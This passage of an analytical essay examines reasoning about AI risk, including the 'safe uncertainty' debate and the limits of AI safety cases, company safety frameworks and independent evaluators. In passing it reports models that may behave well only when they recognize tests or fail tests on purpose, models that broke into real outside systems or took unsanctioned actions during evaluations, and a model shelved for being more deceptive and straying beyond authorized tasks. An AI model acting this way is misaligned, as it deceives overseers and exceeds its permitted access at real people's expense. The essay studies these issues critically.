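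The record of the post-quantum designs is also discouraging, since a quarter of those that survived the first round were broken later. Cryptographers can at least run an attack and see whether it works. Someone criticising an alignment method on paper can often judge a story about how it would fail only by how plausible it sounds, so considerable risk would remain if a few years passed without a good story.

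### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Others have argued for going ahead with AI without any such search. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that "we should take the plunge". In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he adds that most living Americans have never known truly radical technological change. The blogger Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, in which he named the fallacy and summed up the reasoning as "the situation is completely uncertain, therefore it'll be fine".

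Alexander looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument by imagining a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Cowen may have been relying on a base rate, since about a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity. But people could equally count the dozen or so times that, by Alexander's account, a more intelligent human species wiped out its predecessor. Cowen might also have meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. By that reasoning, thinking of more harmless reasons for the starship's visit would lower the risk. If he meant that an unproven risk counts as zero, he was repeating the mistake about BSE.

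Alexander recommends assigning a probability of 50% to a statement you know nothing about. This has the same weakness as counting scenarios, because the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. "Extinction or not" gives 50%, while "extinction, stagnation or prosperity" gives a third. His own estimate of 33% doesn't rest on this rule, since he says it comes from thinking about the question a lot. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI* argued more simply that radical uncertainty about AI's safety should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic.

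Cowen's best point is that destroying things is easier than creating them, so "the argument that destruction is imminent is easy by comparison". Anyone describing a good future has to explain how many things fit together. People who argue about the subject for long enough will therefore grow more pessimistic, whether or not the danger is real.

The fault-tree experiments give this some support. People underestimate the likelihood of whatever a diagram leaves out, and a list of disasters leaves out most of the ways things could go well. But they would also underestimate the likelihood of dangers missing from the list. Cowen has a good reason not to treat a vivid story as evidence that disaster is likely. His point doesn't count against Christiano's use of failure stories, because Christiano rejects a method if it *could* fail, even if failure is unlikely.

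The newsletter *AI #5* notes that Cowen argued from uncertainty, from competition with China, and from the disruption that was coming anyway. The arguments about China and disruption could justify going ahead at considerable risk, but they need evidence about what rivals will do and what would be lost by waiting.

Cowen made a different argument in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023). He said that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give the state more power to reduce a risk that is far from certain. He has also complained that about 20 years of serious discussion had not produced a single mathematical model of how the world would end. Critics pointed to models that multiply the probabilities of successive steps, from building a capable AI to irreparable damage. Cowen's argument here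 is better than the one Alexander attacked, because he disputes the evidence for danger instead of treating ignorance as a reason to feel safe.

### Do pessimists make the same mistake?

Pessimists face the opposite charge, that they conclude alignment will fail because they can't see how it could succeed. *How could we know that an AGI system will have good* asks the reader to imagine launching an AGI with at least 50% confidence that it will bring the period of danger to a good end, and asks what could justify that confidence short of a proof. The question is fair, but if nobody can answer it, that shows only that the confidence is unjustified. Pessimists need a separate reason to think that disaster is likely.

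Many of them cite instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow describes it as the thesis that a wide range of goals call for the same means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that this thesis gives us reason to consider catastrophe "the default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence.

Readers of Christiano's post argued over what "default" means. He had originally called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode. A critic objected that it would happen under any simple scheme anyone could currently write down. Christiano reworded the sentence, but said that even if optimizing for almost any goal leads to egregious misalignment, developers' attempts to build useful AI need not.

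Another commenter compared AI to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would collapse immediately, yet anyone who bets that newly finished bridges will stay up will almost always win, because engineers don't choose designs at random. The commenter accepted that AI might be different, for instance if a system behaved well until it was too late to correct it, but thought the case for disaster had to rest on specific reasons like that. Someone replied that the comparison "relies on literally anybody anywhere being able to sketch a bridge" that stands up, and that nobody could do this for AI. Someone else added that bridges did fall down quite often for thousands of years, before builders had exact models.

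Both sides of this exchange can be right, because the share of bad designs matters much less when people can recognise them. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 possible designs fail. If engineers' checks miss half of the bad designs, nearly every design that passes will fail. But if they miss only one bad design in 100,000, about 1% of those that pass will fail.

So pessimists have to show that the methods developers will use are likely to fail even after testing and repair, and that the failures will come too late to fix. The lack of a known solution supports pessimism only to the extent that researchers would have found one by now if it existed, and Christiano said in 2021 that very few people were taking his approach.

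Optimists have to either produce a method and a reason to think it works, or show that developers will notice their mistakes in time to correct them. Christiano was relying partly on developers being lucky in this second way. He thought it much more likely than his critic did that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had "completely changed the game".

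## Do AI safety cases leave out the dangers nobody has thought of?

Before each release, AI developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough, and some use a safety case to justify the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since written them for military aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings.

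A safety case begins with a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough to release to the public". The engineers split it into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and explain why the smaller claims together support the main one. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. For example, a test may have been too easy, or good evidence may support a slightly different claim. The engineers must answer each defeater, change the system or weaken the claim. Finally, somebody decides whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards.

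### A simple safety case

The simplest AI safety case is that a model can't do serious harm because it lacks an ability it would need, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The developers have listed every way the model could do serious harm | Expert workshops, past incidents | There is a danger that nobody listed |
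| Every danger on the list requires the model to break into such systems | Analysis of each danger | The model could persuade an employee to hand over a password |
| The model can't break into them | It fails a set of hacking tests | The tests are weak, or the model failed them on purpose |
| It won't gain the ability while people are using it | The developers don't plan to retrain it | Users connect it to better tools |

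If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, there is only an 81% chance that all four are. Perfect hacking tests would raise this only to 86%, because the other three claims would be as uncertain as before. If any claim is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect safety, though disaster won't necessarily follow.

Google reasons in much this way. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets out the minimum capability level a model would need for each. Google keeps looking for new kinds of risk, and it sets alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches one of these levels. But if a model reaches none of them, Google deems the risk acceptable, with no allowance for dangers missing from the list.

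### Fallacies in real safety cases

Engineers in older industries also have to worry about incomplete lists of dangers. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for bad reasoning in three real safety cases, chosen from eight public ones they found because non-experts could follow them. Two of the researchers read each case separately, then agreed on 45 fallacies: 29 in the case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, 14 in the case for running European airspace as a single system, and two in the case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

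The most common problem in the aircraft separation case was irrelevant evidence. For example, its writers gave four premises for the claim that pilots' training was well designed, but three showed only that someone had specified parts of the training. In the airspace case, the writers argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, but they didn't consider what might go wrong when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

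Only one passage, in the waste case, looked to a reviewer like an argument from ignorance, and both reviewers later agreed that its reasoning was sound. Greenwell and colleagues say that citing a lack of contrary evidence isn't a fallacy if somebody has searched for it thoroughly enough, a requirement close to Cummings's second condition. Their example of the fallacy is a safety case whose writers say they have identified all credible hazards because no evidence of others exists, but don't mention any search.

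Three documents, two of them preliminary, can't show how common the fallacy is, but they do suggest that professional engineers rarely commit it openly. An assumption can still conceal that a list of dangers is incomplete. The waste case covers ten million years, yet its writers assumed that anyone who disturbed the site would have present-day technology or something moderately better. The reviewers found it hard to see how anyone could avoid such an assumption.

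The reviewers' results also give a rough estimate of how many fallacies they both missed. In the airspace case, one reviewer found ten fallacies and the other found eight, and four were the same. So the second reviewer caught 40% of the fallacies the first found. If he caught the same share of all the fallacies, there were about 20, and both reviewers missed about six. The true number could be higher, because some fallacies may be hard for anyone to spot. AI developers could make the same estimate whenever two teams review a safety case separately.

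### The charge against AI companies

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a detailed criticism of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frameworks are policies that set out how a company will handle severe risks. They compare developing AI to crossing a minefield. A company should avoid the mines it can detect and get better at detecting them, but it also needs a way to avoid the mines it can't detect. They found that the companies did best at avoiding the dangers they could detect and did almost nothing about the ones they couldn't.

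Their main complaint is that the companies list foreseeable dangers without estimating the total risk. They wanted each company to estimate the chances that it had failed to anticipate a danger, that its tests would miss one, and that its safeguards would fail. None of the frameworks included a method for making these estimates or a limit on how much residual risk the company would accept.

Collman and colleagues also say that several companies treat test results as upper limits on what a model can do. A test shows only that a model can do *at least* this much, since someone may later get more out of it with better tools or further training. For example, where Google DeepMind wrote of models "reaching" a dangerous level, they insert the missing words "assessed as". The distinction matters because a framework has to deal with models that reach the level without anyone noticing. They credit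 Anthropic for accepting that it can't fully trust any test.

Anthropic had gone further than the others in one respect, promising to make "a compelling case" that every threat it was not evaluating carried no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues call super-persuasive AI an obvious counterexample. In the same policy, Anthropic had recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand them well enough. The researchers argue that Anthropic could have justified leaving them out by estimating that the risk was below some figure, but not by citing a lack of understanding.

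They also noticed that the promise covered each unevaluated threat separately, not all of them together. If there were a hundred such threats, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, Anthropic could reasonably call every one of them small, but the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe is nearly 10%.

Meta's framework came closest to a plain argument from ignorance. Meta would consider a catastrophic outcome only if it could identify a causal pathway to that outcome and define a scenario it could simulate. Collman and colleagues accept that a failed search for a pathway is some evidence that none exists, but they object to Meta giving no weight to dangers for which it has not identified one.

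Some of these complaints are about dangers that people had thought of but couldn't measure, such as persuasion, which Anthropic had named. Collman and colleagues would accept a rough guess for dangers that nobody has named, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by routes the company hasn't anticipated. The fault-tree experiments suggest that such a guess would usually be too low. It would still be useful, because a company that published a 5% figure would have to explain why it was going ahead.

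### What the companies say now

Anthropic's promise no longer appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Instead, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain how the company chose which threats to assess, how much risk remains from each, what the overall risk is, and why the benefits justify it. This meets part of the criticism, though the policy doesn't require numbers. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the governance research group GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

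Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 makes eight main claims about misalignment, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". This claim is the first row of the table above, and writing it down lets reviewers challenge it. Another claim is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It says that each argument makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

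Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic lists one they might share: models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If models behave well whenever they recognize a test, that could undermine the evidence from both earlier and current models.

Better models have also made some tests less informative. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

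In the month that Collman and colleagues' article appeared, OpenAI replaced the framework they had criticized. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the new version remained the foundation of its approach. The *Preparedness Framework* focuses on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability counts as a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. The framework also has Research Categories for threats that the company understands less well. Even so, the requirement that a risk be measurable resembles Meta's demand for a scenario that it could simulate, and a danger that nobody can measure could still be large.

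The lists have grown since 2025. Google now has a capability level for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI covers manipulation and loss of control in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The additions are welcome, but they show that the earlier lists were incomplete.

### How defenders answer

Defenders of safety cases argue that writing an argument down lets others challenge its assumptions. Collman and colleagues could criticize Anthropic's promise only because Anthropic had published it. But publishing an assumption helps only if somebody can check whether it is true. Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests, to stop people from using its models to make weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in these filters that it hadn't noticed earlier, and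 revised its previous assessment of the risk. Outsiders could read that Anthropic relied on the filters but couldn't easily check whether they were working.

Another answer is that reviewers will find the defeaters that the developers missed, and sometimes they do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined non-public data behind Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research.

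Reviewers can also help just by asking for records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. Staff noticed the omission while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

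Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four serious incidents and no others. This is much better evidence than the first search, because Anthropic could check the scan against cases it already knew about. Four cases are a small test, though. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four may also be easier to find than any that remain, since Anthropic had already found them once.

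Safety margins, staged release and monitoring can protect against some dangers that nobody has listed. A thick-walled pressure vessel will survive many loads its designer never imagined. Collman and colleagues point out that such designs can still fail in unexpected ways, for example when the metal turns brittle, and thicker walls may not help then.

Staged release works best for frequent, visible and reversible harms. Like the cholesterol drug trial, it can miss rare ones. A model could get through 10,000 uses without an incident and still cause 300,000 incidents in a billion uses. Staged release can also miss harms that appear slowly, as with BSE, or that the people monitoring the model don't recognize.

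It also does nothing about harm that happens before release. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred during tests that an outside partner had built, when a model that was supposed to be in a simulation had access to the real internet. In separate AISI tests with internet access deliberately switched on, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says these actions affected real people and organizations. A safety case that covers only the decision to release a model would not cover any of these events.

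Defenders correctly say that no engineering field can rule out every unknown, as the waste case illustrates. Collman and colleagues ask only that companies assume they have missed something, estimate how much it matters, and stop if the total risk is too high. They add that a failed bridge won't kill a billion people, so its builders can tolerate unknowns that would be unacceptable in a technology whose developers discuss the risk of human extinction.

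### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues, who specialize in safety engineering, make a similar criticism of research on AI safety cases. They say it presents a system as safe because the developer "cannot find issues with the system" at the time of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

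They propose that developers start the safety case before training and keep revising it until they retire the model. Developers would first try to remove each hazard, and reduce its likelihood or severity only if they couldn't. They would log every hazard and the actions they took, and a named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Developers addressing the risk of biological weapons start with the training data. A model learns dangerous biology from this data, and the collection is too large for developers to remove all the dangerous material. So they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and document the remaining risk.

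Removing a hazard at the source has the same advantage as Yudkowsky's hashed passwords. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen, its developers don't have to foresee every trick for getting the recipe out of it. A hazard log would also have made it harder to leave persuasion aside. But a log contains only hazards that somebody has identified. Feakins and colleagues' sample safety case supports the claim that a model will not have a catastrophic impact by addressing two dangers, weapons and deceptive AI. They offer these only as examples, but a real safety case would also need an argument that the list was complete.

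The comparison with aircraft is also a little generous to AI, because aircraft designers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, while AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a trained network will do. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work on AI. Until better methods exist, AI developers will have to rely heavily on tests and on people who try to prove the developers wrong.

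### Evaluators inside the companies

Schneier advised having the best available experts attack a design for years. AI companies have recently moved towards this. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models.

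Earlier reviewers had much less freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it didn't remove anything. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

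Embedded evaluators can see internal data that no outsider could, including whether a safeguard is actually running. In other ways they fall short of what Schneier wanted. The companies choose their evaluators, whereas anyone can attack a published cipher. OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, so they too may miss a danger that neither side thought to include. METR works with both companies, so a danger METR overlooks could be missed at both. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of a risk report to comment within 30 days, whereas Schneier had years in mind.

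Anthropic has a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and it wants its internal testers to become better at getting past its safeguards than all the programme's participants combined. Comparing the two groups would give some idea of how much the internal testers miss, at least for this kind of flaw.

Approval also means more if reviewers sometimes refuse it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

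A month earlier, according to Axios, OpenAI had been slowing the release of an Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI treated its failure to rule out a danger as a reason to wait, which is the reverse of an argument from ignorance. In both cases, however, OpenAI already knew which danger to look for.
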